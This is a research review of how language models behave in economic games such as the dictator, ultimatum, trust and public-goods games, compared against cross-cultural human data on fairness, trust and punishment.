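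Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 offered about half of the pot, regardless of its size. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick offered between 2 and 20 percent, depending on the wording. For comparison, people playing the dictator game give 28 percent on average, according to the meta-analysis that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses as a benchmark.

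Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the offers. They swap α and β and report logarithms, so the values here are converted to match the formula above. The values for people, from a meta-analysis, are about 0.42 for β and 0.49 for α. A person with exactly these weights would keep everything, though only just. Of the nine models they could fit, eight had a β between 1.5 and 3.7, and the ninth, Maverick, had a β of about 0.17. They could not fit Gemma 3 because its offers never varied.

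The size of these estimates is less certain than it looks. A β above 1 means that a player would throw away its own money to reduce its lead, and a dictator game offers no chance to do that. Cook and colleagues also estimate how noisy each model's choices are, but the offers only show how quickly choices become less common below half and above half. Because they are estimating three unknowns from two quantities, strong aversion with a lot of noise fits the data as well as weaker aversion with little noise. The offers do show whether a model's β is above or below 0.5, and most of these models are on the opposite side from the average person.

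Earlier models also preferred even splits. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the flagship models of mid-2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Most gave exactly $50 of $100 in the dictator game. Across six games, equal weight on both players' payoffs best fitted the models' choices, while a weight of 0.6 on the player's own payoff best fitted human choices. The models' answers also varied far less than human answers.

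### How easily the split moves

A model's role in the game can matter as much as who made it. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1 percent when it advised the dictator, but gave about 46 percent when it played the dictator itself. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended 6 percent as an adviser and gave 51 percent when Cook and colleagues told it to play "Player A". A user who asks such a model for advice would see a different standard of fairness than a company that lets it negotiate.

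Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. The trader can offer a buyer a discount but receives the full price if the buyer declines, so any discount is a gift. Both Llama 4 models now chose a discount of zero. This is limited evidence that their preferences are unstable, because few people would give an institutional buyer money for nothing either. Context changes what people think a game is about, as it did for the Orma when they recognised a *harambee*.

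Cook and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity directly. They gave models pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in internal activity, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while a model played moved its offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 began to share. A vector built from the currency trade also worked in the plain dictator game, which suggests that these models represent self-interest and fairness in a fairly general way. Describing a fictional American for the model to imitate changed offers much less, except with Gemma 3.

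### Ultimatum offers from 2 to 68 percent

Two studies from early 2026 give average ultimatum offers for sixteen models. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models divide sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models the instructions from a 2011 experiment in villages in Northeast India. The original researchers wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so the instructions explain that a proposer who expects a money-minded responder should offer the minimum. The new prompts also told the models to answer as if they were human, so the results don't strictly measure the models' default behavior.

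The table combines both studies with a few human averages.

| Proposer | Average offer, % | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | urge low offers |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | urge low offers |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6 | urge low offers |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | plain |
| *Villagers in Northeast India* | 19 | urge low offers |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20 | urge low offers |
| GPT-4 | 23 | urge low offers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | plain |
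| *Quichua, Ecuador* | 25 | plain |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28 | urge low offers |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33 | plain |
| GPT-4o | 34 | urge low offers |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | urge low offers |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | urge low offers |
| *University students* | 42–48 | plain |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | plain |
| GPT-5.1 | 45 | urge low offers |
| *Lamalera, Indonesia* | 57 | plain |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | plain |
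| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | plain |

Even under plain instructions, the models' offers spanned a wider range than those of the fifteen societies. GPT-5 mini offered less than any of the societies, and two small models offered more than any of them.

The averages can mislead. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44 percent resembles a student's, but no version of the model typically offers that share. When it played for itself against another AI over $10, it gave away everything. It advised a person facing an AI to offer about 10 percent, and a person facing another person to offer about 25 percent.

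Offers above half are the strangest result, because a proposer who wants to avoid rejection can usually do so by offering half. Araujo and Uhlig call this the altruistic mode and suspect that preference tuning has made some models too polite. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they instead report that the models' explanations refer to the risk of rejection, which isn't an altruistic motive. Some models may also misread the prompt, which gives them $10 "to distribute" and asks for one amount to keep and one to distribute. A model could enter 10 for the second amount without meaning to give everything away.

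Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered between $90 and $99 out of $100 in the 2024 test by Xie, Liu and their co-authors, but it offered 2 percent in the later test by Polachek and colleagues. A selfish proposer would want to keep $99, so in the earlier test the model may sometimes have stated its own share instead of the other player's.

### Do the offers anticipate rejection?

People generally offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, only five did the same: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse.

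Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models don't understand the difference between the games, but the models may instead be following the instructions they were given. The instructions for both games recommend the minimum offer, but those for the ultimatum game include a longer argument for it. A model that follows advice would therefore offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the threat of rejection.

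The villagers' average of 19 percent is also far below the roughly 40 percent that people usually offer. Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the villagers' average, but people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, while Opus's share went up and down. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Anthropic's models offered much more in that test, averaging 40 to 50 percent, which is close to the range Henrich (2000) gives for industrial societies. OpenAI's newest models offered less than Anthropic's.

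### Preference or recall?

Language models are trained on text about these experiments. When Cook and colleagues asked Phi 4 to justify a gift of 40 percent, it answered that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". This is true of the ultimatum game, but Phi 4 was playing the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer. In Polachek and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about what to offer included the sentence "I remember from studies that people don't always act purely rationally." A model may therefore make a fair offer by drawing on the research literature, without any concern for the other player.

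In August 2026, Bin Tareaf changed the rules of the ultimatum game for twelve open-weight models to separate recall from a response to the payoffs. Responders were offered 10 to 50 points out of 100, as usual, but received 40 points if they rejected the offer. A responder who wants points should now reject any offer below 40. Only the one model trained for reasoning used that threshold. Two others moved partway toward it, two moved away from it, and three never had a clear threshold. One model began to reject low offers only under the new rules, and its threshold was where people usually set theirs in the original game, which looks very much like recall.

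Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models reproduce the textbook solution to a well-known game without the systematic deviations that people show. Gemma 3 fits this account. When it gave nothing, it explained the choice as "rational self-interest". But the textbook solution to the dictator game is to give nothing, and most of the models in the Federal Reserve paper gave about half. The literature contains both the textbook solution and the experiments that contradict it, so recall could produce either kind of play.

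### Trust and its repayment

Early work on the trust game reported a close match between models and people. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 play the sender as 53 invented people, each with $10. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average, compared with $6.00 for human players in an earlier study.

In a second version of the game, the receiver could not return anything. People then sent $3.60, about 40 percent less than before, while GPT-4 sent $6.30, 9 percent less. The amount GPT-4 sent therefore depended much less on the chance of a return, and most of what looked like trust in GPT-4 was probably generosity. Xie, Chen and their co-authors emphasise that GPT-4 and people both sent less, which is correct, but the amount people sent fell four times as much in dollars.

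*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in the winter of 2023–24 without giving them a persona. In a single round, the models sent about as much as people, but differed more from them in how much they returned and how they behaved over several rounds. The human players were 82 women from an experiment on testosterone.

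For the receiver's side of the game, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated how much of the money twenty models expect a receiver to return before they know anything about that receiver. The procedure works as follows:

1. The model sees five past transactions, in which senders invested $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and the experimenter tripled the money.
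2. It predicts what fraction the next receiver will return.
3. The researchers simulate five new transactions from this prediction and show them to the model in place of the old ones.
4. They repeat this thirty times, from starting points between 10 and 90 percent.

Suppose the first receivers return 90 percent, well above the model's prior expectation, and the model predicts 75. The next five transactions will then show returns of around 75 percent, and the model may predict 65. Five transactions carry little information, so the starting point soon stops affecting the predictions, and they settle around the prior expectation.

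GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human average return of 37 percent. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast, the newest models tested, predicted lower returns. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two separate peaks.

The prompt asked the model to imagine that it was a behavioural economist and predict what someone else would do. A model could predict well because its training data included the research, yet return nothing when it plays the game itself. Yan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 play the receiver. The model's expectations predicted how much it returned slightly better than the human benchmark did, with a typical error of 0.119 compared with 0.127. Assuming that every return rate was equally likely gave an error of 0.161. Expectations and behaviour seem to be related in this model, but the human average predicts its behaviour almost as well.

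Models differ widely in how much trust they show when they play economic games. Affonso's trust index ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. In the human studies Affonso cites, senders hand over about half of their money. A model's trust was better predicted by its developer than by its size or generation.

### Which humans?

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim of a match with people in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They gave three small models 121 games in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points each and mutual defection 5, while the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone varied. The correlation with people's cooperation rates was 0.89 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.79 for Qwen2.5 7B, which played closer to the textbook solution,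 and 0.70 for Mistral 7B.

The people were more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, with an average age of 31, and were a more varied group than a class of economics students. But a correlation across games mostly shows whether cooperation rises and falls with the payoffs, as it would in almost any population. The textbook solution alone correlated with the visitors' choices at 0.78, so Llama's 0.89 improves on an already high baseline. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had no second population to compare with, so they could not tell whether Llama plays like people in general or like people in Barcelona.

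Llama matched the human pattern only after the researchers reworded the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to throw out answers with logical errors. When Llama answered with a single word, its choices looked almost random, so a user who simply asks it to choose will get a different result. The procedure doesn't produce human-like play by itself, since Mistral and Qwen went through it too and didn't match the human pattern.

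Other studies use human samples that are harder to tie to a particular culture. Xie, Liu and their co-authors took theirs from MobLab, an online platform for economic games, where the trials covered 88,595 people according to Teo's survey. Affonso, Bin Tareaf, and Yan and colleagues use averages from meta-analyses. These averages are better than a single unusual sample for judging whether a model is within the normal range. But pooling removes the differences between societies, and a pooled average probably reflects the students who take part in most experiments more than anyone else.

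A model whose offers in the ultimatum game match a pooled average of 40 percent could resemble Western students or could have learned the average itself. To find out whose norms it reproduces, researchers would have to compare it with several populations that played under the same instructions.

### One default or several?

An even split in the ultimatum game is too common across societies to identify a player as WEIRD. The dictator game is more informative because Western students most often give nothing, so a model that gives half almost every time is much fairer than they are. Adults in industrialised societies tend to be at the fair end of the human range, which puts them closer to such a model, but the amounts they give differ from person to person, while the model's hardly vary.

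Exaggerated fairness is therefore a reasonable description of OLMo 2, Phi 4 and several of the 2024 flagships. It doesn't describe Gemma 3 and GPT-5 mini, which are more selfish than the average person in any of the fifteen societies, or models that share as players but advise others to keep everything. Some models hardly have a default, because small changes in the prompt produce opposite behaviour.

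The most recent Claude models are perhaps the best candidates for a WEIRD default, because they offer 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game. But they too fall outside the human range in another game. Affonso had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate, people cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did.

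## Do models punish the way any human society does?

No published test shows a language model punishing like the people of any particular society. Some models pay to punish at almost every opportunity, and others never do. In two studies from 2026, the option to punish mostly lowered contributions or left them unchanged. This resembles the results from Muscat and Athens but probably has a different cause.

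To say that a model punishes like a particular society, we need to know whether it gives up earnings to punish, whom it punishes, and whether contributions then rise. Any one of these alone can mislead. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, students in every city punished free riders about equally severely, so we could tell Boston from Muscat by whom students punished but not by their willingness to pay for it. Contributions stayed flat in Muscat, where students often punished contributors, but they would also stay flat in a group that never punished anyone.

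The effect of punishment also depends on the rules. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 7,100 people who played 360 versions of the game, which differed in features such as the number of rounds and whether players could communicate. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent. A difference between a model and a human population can therefore count as cultural only if both played the same version.

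### Do models pay to punish?

The simplest test is to tell a model that someone has behaved badly and ask whether it will give up points to punish them. Li and Shirado (2025) ran this test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* using two games, in both of which the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

In the second-party game, the model was the victim. It and a partner each started with 100 points and could give the other 50, which the experimenters doubled. The model had given its 50 points and the partner had given none, so the model held 50 points and the partner 200. In the third-party game, the model was an onlooker with 100 points. Participant B had taken points from Participant C, so B gained 30 and C lost 50.

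Each model answered 100 times. The table pairs standard models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Type | Punished as victim, % | Punished as onlooker, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | standard | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | reasoning | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | standard | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 90 | 95 |
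| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 79 | 100 |

With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished less as a victim and more as an onlooker, the same direction of change as in the DeepSeek models.

GPT-4o seems to give more weight to wrongs done to others than to wrongs done to itself. But the offences also differ, since the partner only failed to give while B took. A 30-point fine also cancels B's gain exactly but leaves the partner with 170 points.

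These rates don't match the models to a society either. The share of human onlookers who punished a dictator for giving nothing varied widely between societies, but those onlookers had to give up a fifth of their money to do it. The models gave up 6 percent of theirs, to punish someone who had taken from another player. Punishment should be more common in any society when it is cheaper and the offence is worse. The models also had no chance to punish anyone who had behaved well, so the games cannot reveal antisocial punishment. Li and Shirado ran the games only in English, which they list as a limitation because cultures differ in how they enforce norms.

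### Punishment or reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice of how to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions, and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

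The human figures come from a 2006 experiment with a similar design. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders, % | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 18.3 | near 0 by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 0.00 |
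| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 0.60 |

Llama 3.3 70B contributed as much as people did and, like them, nearly always ended up in the sanctioning group. But people punished more often than they rewarded, by about five to three, while Llama rewarded about seventeen times as often as it punished. Judged only by its contributions, Llama would have looked like a good imitation of human cooperation.

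The ratios are low partly because a group without free riders has few people to punish. This doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's behavior, since its groups left almost a third of their tokens out of the pot and still used rewards almost exclusively. Rewards also leave the group with more tokens than punishments do, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four.

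The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent explained that, without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". In Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. Reasoning made less difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, so those two rows are the least reliable.

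The contrast between the two types of model may be out of date. The 2026 benchmark *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in one-round social dilemmas, with reasoning on or off.

### Whom do models punish, and does it help?

The closest copy of the sixteen-city experiment is *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026), which used the same payoffs, group size (four) and number of rounds (ten). The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, an Alibaba model family from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

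Teo mainly examines how models reason about other players. In level-k theory, a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model retrieves a level associated with the type of game and sticks to it, whereas people adjust as they see what others do.

Without punishment, contributions by students in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, randomness, numerical precision, training stage and wording, and none reproduced that decline. Average contributions rose slightly over the rounds at every model size. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost always contributed its usual amount when Teo told it that it was in the final round.

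The table shows the results after Teo added punishment. The fourth column gives the extra punishment a player received for each additional token contributed, so a positive number means more generous players were punished more. The last column gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it imposed in the next.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token | Retaliation |
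|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

With punishment, the six agents' final-round contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. In people, according to Teo, punishment raises them by about 12. The comparison is unfair to the agents, because none of them could have risen by 12 when contributions were capped at 20 tokens and even the 32-billion-parameter model gave 8.01 without punishment. People gain so much because their contributions would otherwise collapse by the last round, which the agents' contributions never did. However, the cap doesn't explain why the agents' contributions fell.

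Twelve tokens is not a universal human result either. Across the sixteen cities, the change in average contribution over all ten rounds ranged from −0.7 tokens in Riyadh and Athens to +9.2 in Melbourne. Based only on the direction of the change, Qwen 2.5 would belong with Riyadh, Athens and Muscat. Three of its six sizes also punished generous players more, which strengthens the resemblance.

### Why the likeness to antisocial punishment is weak

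Teo found almost no sign of revenge, the most likely motive for antisocial punishment among people. In the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, generous players received more punishment in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. Teo concludes that these agents target the most conspicuous contributor by reflex. A small model may simply be matching numbers, assigning the largest punishment to the member with the largest contribution.

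The 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this explanation. In the first round it punished low contributors more, by 0.54 for each token they held back, and only later punished generous ones more.

The lack of retaliation is uncertain. The punishment prompts that Teo prints list each member's contribution in the current round but not the punishment the agent has received. If the agents had no other record of it, they couldn't have taken revenge, and the design alone would produce correlations near zero.

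Teo treats the finding on targets as secondary and in need of replication, because it changes direction with model size and shifts substantially with wording. To test the wording, Teo called the same sanction "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points". No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, but the differences were large. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution was 5.92 tokens under "points" and 10.70 under "punishment", a gap more than twice the drop in the table. The 7-billion-parameter model contributed 16.03 tokens under "fee", more than it gave without punishment. The table uses the results for "deduction", so using "fee" instead would have reversed the effect for that model.

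Teo also cautions that the agents may have punished more than the data show, because the software that turned their written replies into numbers recorded zero when it couldn't find a number. Teo expects this to have little effect on the measures of targeting and retaliation. False zeros scattered at random would leave the direction of targeting unchanged but make it look weaker than it was.

Teo's measure also differs from the human one because it doesn't account for how much the punisher gave. If an agent gave 20 tokens and two other members gave 15 and 5, punishing the 15-token giver more heavily would count toward the antisocial pattern, even though both members gave less than the agent.

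The six model sizes come from one developer and probably learned from much the same text. If they had learned a society's habit of punishing contributors from it, most of the larger ones should show that habit, but the largest tended toward the opposite.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar game with twelve open-weight models in August 2026 and also found that punishment could reduce contributions. Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. The typical model bought punishment at least once in 97 percent of its games, and contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on it. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

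These figures measure how much punishment agents bought, not who received it. But several of the models gave nearly everything by the last round even without punishment. When everyone in a group contributes that much, any punishment falls on a contributor, whatever the motive.

No published study seems to have compared a model's punishment with each of the sixteen city samples. Teo compared round-by-round data only with St. Gallen, and only for the game without punishment. Bin Tareaf's human benchmark for punishment comes from a single experiment published in 2000. Neither comparison could show whether a model punishes more like students in Boston or in Muscat.

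### Sparing Claude and heavy-handed Gemini

The largest gap between models comes from an experiment in which successful strategies spread. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had twelve copies of a model play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, agents met in pairs, and one agent, the donor, decided how much to give up, knowing how the recipient had treated its previous partner. The recipient gained twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

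Without punishment, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations. In a second version, donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units. Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65 percent and Claude in 0.06 percent. Compared with the version without punishment, average wealth was substantially lower for Gemini, higher for Claude and almost the same for GPT-4o.

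Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to do better, but this is doubtful because Claude almost never punished. Each of the five runs had ten generations, each generation played the game twice, and six pairs met in each of the game's twelve rounds, which makes 7,200 encounters. Claude punished in 0.06 percent of them, or about four times. The threat of punishment may have helped, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But chance could also explain much of the gain, because Claude's results varied greatly between runs and two of its five runs without punishment never became cooperative.

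Claude could also sanction stingy recipients by giving them less, which used fewer of its own resources than punishing them. One tenth-generation strategy opened with a donation of 62 percent and cut donations to anyone who had given less than 24 percent. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether four punishments in 7,200 encounters is a low rate by any human society's standards.

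### Who supplies the stakes?

A more basic objection is that these games may not reveal a model's own norms. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the experimenters decide what is at stake. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the goal was to maximise their units. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set no such goal, but they explained the payoffs and called the game a public goods game, which a model probably recognises from its training text. On this view, the results follow largely from the payoffs, and they show that models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would follow in a situation without a score.

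Researchers also set the stakes in laboratory experiments with people, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory, and very little about what models act as if they care about. Their example is a purchasing agent that is told to "get a good deal" and also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent, with no payoff table to show which matters more.

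The objection is strong against claims that a group of models has developed a norm of its own. For Anagnou and Salge, a shared habit is a norm only if members maintain it by reacting to one another, and if a similar group could have settled on a different habit. One of their tests removes the means of reward and punishment to see whether the habit disappears. Teo's agents contributed slightly more without punishment, so punishment was not sustaining their contributions. Their giving looks more like what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity, a habit that people once enforced in their communities and that the model has copied from their writing.

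The objection is weaker when applied to differences between models. Claude and Gemini had the same goal and payoffs in the donor game, yet Gemini punished more than 200 times as often, so the difference must come from the models. Payoffs also can't explain why GPT-4o punished a thief in 98 of 100 trials, since it lost points by doing so and could gain nothing, and Li and Shirado hadn't told it to maximise anything.

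In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues partly removed the supplied stakes. Their agents shared a fishing lake and received no payoff table, so they had to learn from experience what overfishing and punishment did. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and they could vote on a common rule. The models still differed in how long their groups lasted. When fish stocks recovered quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on more cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds.

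The experimenters gave each agent an opening belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". In the language-model groups, they switched off voting and learning from successful neighbours to find out what kept the groups going. They switched off punishment only in a separate simulation with simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then collapsed faster. The role of punishment among the language models therefore remains unknown.

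## Does naming a country make a model follow that country's norms?

Naming a country in the prompt changes a model's answers, but often not toward that country's norms. In the largest test, a simulated version of the Global Preference Survey, models did better than chance at guessing which people within a country are more altruistic, but were poor at predicting how countries differ. Models playing members of small-scale societies rejected many offers that the real members would have accepted.

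Country prompting means telling a model to answer or act as a person from a named country or society. It needs no further training, and researchers also use it to try out surveys and experiments before they pay for fieldwork. Khan and colleagues had little success steering survey answers this way, but few of their questions concerned altruism, trust or punishment.

### Three ways to match a population

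A simulated population can match a real one in who gives which answer within a country, how countries rank against each other, and how much people disagree. Matching on one doesn't guarantee matching on the others. In an example with invented numbers, researchers ask a younger and an older person in each of two countries how much they trust others, from 0 to 10, and a model then simulates all four people.

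| | Younger person | Older person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, real | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Country A, simulated | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Country B, real | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Country B, simulated | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Within each country, the model correctly makes the older person more trusting, so real and simulated answers correlate perfectly. But the model wrongly ranks Country A above Country B, and it puts the generations only 1 point apart when the real gap is 4. A correlation within one country cannot reveal either mistake, because it stays the same when everyone's answers shift equally or the gaps between them shrink in proportion.

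To behave like people in Country B, a model needs to get the country's average right. A good match between individuals would help little if the model wrongly treated the whole country as suspicious of strangers.

### The simulated Global Preference Survey

In February 2026, *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* reported all three kinds of comparison. The researchers had models answer in place of about 70,000 of the respondents to the Global Preference Survey, in 74 countries. Each prompt began "You are [age]-year-old [gender], living in [region], [country]". It then described the person's self-rated cognitive skills and told the model to make its own choice. Sums of money in the questions were in local currency.

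The researchers machine-translated the prompts into 42 local languages. They sent one question per request, so no request included the model's earlier answers. They tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, and ran the survey on GPT-4o-mini twice, once in local languages and once in English.

Within each country, the researchers then correlated the simulated answers with the real ones. Random answers would give a positive correlation in about half of the countries. On average over the eight runs, the correlation was positive in 92.5 percent of countries for altruism and 85.3 percent for negative reciprocity, but only 50.7 percent for trust. The table gives the figures for each run. The fifth column shows how much simulated trust changes with each step up in self-rated mathematical skill. Among real people, the change is 0.05. The last column concerns differences between countries.

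| Run | Altruism, % of countries positive | Negative reciprocity, % | Trust, % | Trust per step of skill | Country findings reproduced, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 0.12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 0.08 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.6 | 97.3 | 75.7 | 0.04 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 54.1 | −0.01 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, in English | 95.9 | 98.6 | 36.5 | −0.05 | 7 |
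| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.9 | 77.0 | 24.3 | −0.08 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2 | 66.2 | 24.3 | −0.12 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 86.5 | 21.6 | −0.12 | 13 |

GPT-4o did much worse than guessing on trust, with a positive correlation in only 16 of 74 countries. The skill column suggests why. Real people who think they are good at mathematics are slightly more trusting than others. The three runs that did best on trust also showed this pattern, while the four that did worst showed the reverse. The prompt gave the models few other facts about each person, so one wrong assumption, perhaps that clever people are suspicious, could have made most of the correlations negative.

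Even where the correlations were positive, the predictions were weak. On average, a difference of 1 unit between two simulated people corresponded to a difference of only 0.09 units between the real ones. When the researchers held gender, age and skill constant, so that people differed mainly in where they lived, this fell to 0.02. The models' modest success therefore came mostly from the personal details in the prompt and very little from the country.

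The low figure for individuals is partly due to missing information. People of the same age and gender in the same town give very different answers, and the prompt doesn't include experiences that might explain why, such as being cheated by a neighbour. National averages should be easier to reproduce, because these personal differences largely cancel out.

### How well did the models tell countries apart?

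The simulated national averages were very stable. When the researchers randomly split each country's simulated people into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.99. Any errors in the averages were therefore consistent, not just noise.

The researchers checked the simulated national averages against 35 published findings about how the real survey's national averages relate to other features of countries. They counted a finding as reproduced if the simulated data showed a statistically significant correlation in the same direction. Across the eight runs, this happened in 53 of 280 tests, or 19 percent. For findings about individuals, such as that women are more altruistic than men, the rate was 65 percent. The table gives some of the correlations between countries.

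| National averages compared | Real people | Simulated people, lowest to highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Patience and income per person | 0.63 | −0.29 to 0.29 |
| Trust and trust in the World Values Survey | 0.51 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Trust and distance from the equator | 0.28 | −0.52 to 0.12 |
| Negative reciprocity and armed conflict | 0.33 | −0.30 to 0.20 |
| Negative reciprocity and distance from the equator | 0.23 | −0.36 to 0.05 |
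| Altruism and strength of family ties | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.57 |

The runs did worst on negative reciprocity, the willingness to punish unfair treatment. They reproduced a finding in 1 of 32 chances, compared with 8 of 56 for trust and 10 of 24 for altruism. Real people in countries with more armed conflict are more willing to punish, but in most runs the simulated people from those countries were less willing.

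The criterion is strict, because some of the original correlations are only about 0.2 and a repeat of the survey with real people might also miss a few of those. In a more lenient check, the researchers compared only the direction of differences. They divided countries into high and low groups on fifteen cultural scales, such as individualism, and compared the groups' preferences. Real and simulated differences had the same direction in 58 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For differences by gender, age and skill, the figure was 79 percent.

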